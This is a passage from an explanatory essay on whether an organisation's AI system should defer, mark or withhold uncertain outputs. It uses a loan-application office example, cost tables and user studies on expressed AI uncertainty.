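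The study by Kim and colleagues suggests roughly when it is better to withhold an uncertain answer. When the AI opened with "I'm not sure" and was wrong, people were right 52.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% without AI. When it opened that way and was right, they were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% without AI. If those rates held elsewhere, a doubtful answer would be worth showing only if it had more than about a 53% chance of being right. The office's deferred decisions have an 80% chance of being right, well above that threshold.

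Nearly everyone in the group without AI searched the internet instead. Users with nowhere else to look gain nothing from a withheld answer unless the system also offers a person who can help. Microsoft recommends giving users time to consent to the handover and warns that frequent handovers disrupt users' work. The offer should also state the expected wait so users can decide whether to stay.

### Marks in the wrong places

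How much these displays can help depends on whether they mark the outputs that are wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of an AI picking puzzle pieces from someone's instructions. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong pieces and couldn't tell right pieces from wrong ones. When the messages also described each piece precisely and expressed doubt on turns the researchers knew to be wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong pieces and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

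A real system cannot identify which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers used the model's uncertainty to decide where to express doubt, people followed the warnings but made no better decisions. The model's uncertainty was higher for a wrong placement than for a right one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The office's signal is far better, since 20% of the decisions it marks would be wrong, compared with only 1% of the rest.

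Too many marks can also make users stop paying attention to them. Also marking the next 600 applications, which have 95% confidence, would lower the error rate among marked decisions to 12.5%, and marking all 10,000 would lower it to 2.14%. Suppose a user bears $20 of the loss from an error, and a check catches 70% of errors but takes a minute, which costs the user 80 cents. A check is then worth $2.80 with 600 marks, $1.75 with 1,200 and 30 cents with 10,000, so with all 10,000 marked, a check costs the user more than it is worth.

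Users may learn to ignore frequent marks well before that point. Kim and colleagues observed people for a single session of about 20 minutes, too short to show how they would react after months of warnings. A product can also force users to slow down with devices such as checklists and timers. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment with 200 people in which such devices helped people deal with wrong suggestions better than explanations did, but the participants disliked them.

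### Marking the office's 600 doubtful decisions

Suppose the office closes its queue, marks the 600 decisions it would have deferred and sends all 10,000 to users. If users check only the marked ones, at a minute each, checking falls from 167 hours to 10. The table uses the same 80 cents for a user's minute and $100 for an error as before:

| Arrangement | Hours of checking | Errors left | Total cost to everyone |
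|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide the 600 | 50 | 112 | $13,600 |
| Users check everything and catch half the errors | 167 | 107 | $18,700 |
| Users check the 600 and catch half the errors in them | 10 | 154 | $15,900 |
| Users check the 600 and catch 70% | 10 | 130 | $13,500 |
| Users check the 600 and catch 90% | 10 | 106 | $11,100 |

Marking uncertain decisions costs less than sending them to the queue if users catch at least 69% of the errors in them. But the 9,400 unmarked decisions still contain 94 errors, however well users check the marked ones. If users had been checking every decision and catching half the errors, checking only the marked ones would save them 157 hours but miss 47 more errors.

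Users may also trust the unmarked decisions more. In the study by Kim and colleagues, though, the first-person phrase seems to have made people more careful even with answers that lacked it. When the AI gave a wrong answer without the phrase, they were right on 43.6% of the questions, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any doubt. The figure was 32.8% for people shown the impersonal phrase. However, the phrases in the study appeared at random. Users who learn that the office usually marks the right decisions would have more reason to check the rest less carefully.

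The table also assumes that users leave the 480 correct marked decisions alone. If they overturned one in ten, they would add 48 errors, costing $4,800. The queue would then be cheaper even if users caught every error among the marked decisions.

### Choosing between marking and deferring

To choose for a single output, an organisation can compare the full cost of deferring it, including any delay, with the cost of marking it:

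cost of marking = cost of the user's check + chance the user ends up wrong × error cost

Users end up wrong when they miss an error or overturn a right answer. With no delay, deferring an application costs the office $7, so marking is cheaper if users end up wrong on fewer than 6.2% of the marked decisions. When 11 applications are already waiting, the delay adds about $7 to the cost of deferring, and the limit rises to about 13%. If an office has a long queue and has to release some doubtful decisions, it should therefore at least mark them.

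This comparison includes the effects on everyone, but users decide whether to check an output based on how it affects them. An applicant has little reason to question a doubtful approval. Someone named in a false news summary may not see it until others have read it. In such cases, the organisation should defer or withhold the output, even if the user could check it quickly.

| Doubtful output | Who can check it, and how fast | Who bears the loss | Better choice |
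|---|---|---|---|
| Citation that a legal tool can't find | The lawyer, in about a minute | Lawyer, client and court | Mark it |
| Income figure read from a blurred payslip | The applicant, in ten seconds | Applicant if too low, office if too high | Mark it, and have a reviewer check it if the loan depends on it |
| Refusal based on a self-employed person's accounts | A trained reviewer, in five minutes or more | Applicant | Defer it |
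| Summary of a news story about a crime suspect | The reader, by opening the story | The suspect and the publisher | Withhold it |

Marking also works better when users can correct the errors they find. A lawyer can delete a citation, but an applicant who spots a wrong refusal needs someone at the office to change it. Suppose the office marks the 600 decisions and offers a review to anyone who asks. All 600 recipients spend a minute each checking, and 300 ask for a review, including 100 of the 120 whose decisions are wrong. The checks cost $480, the reviews $1,200, the reviewers' errors $900, and the 20 unquestioned wrong decisions $2,000. The total is $4,580, compared with $4,200 for sending all 600 to reviewers.
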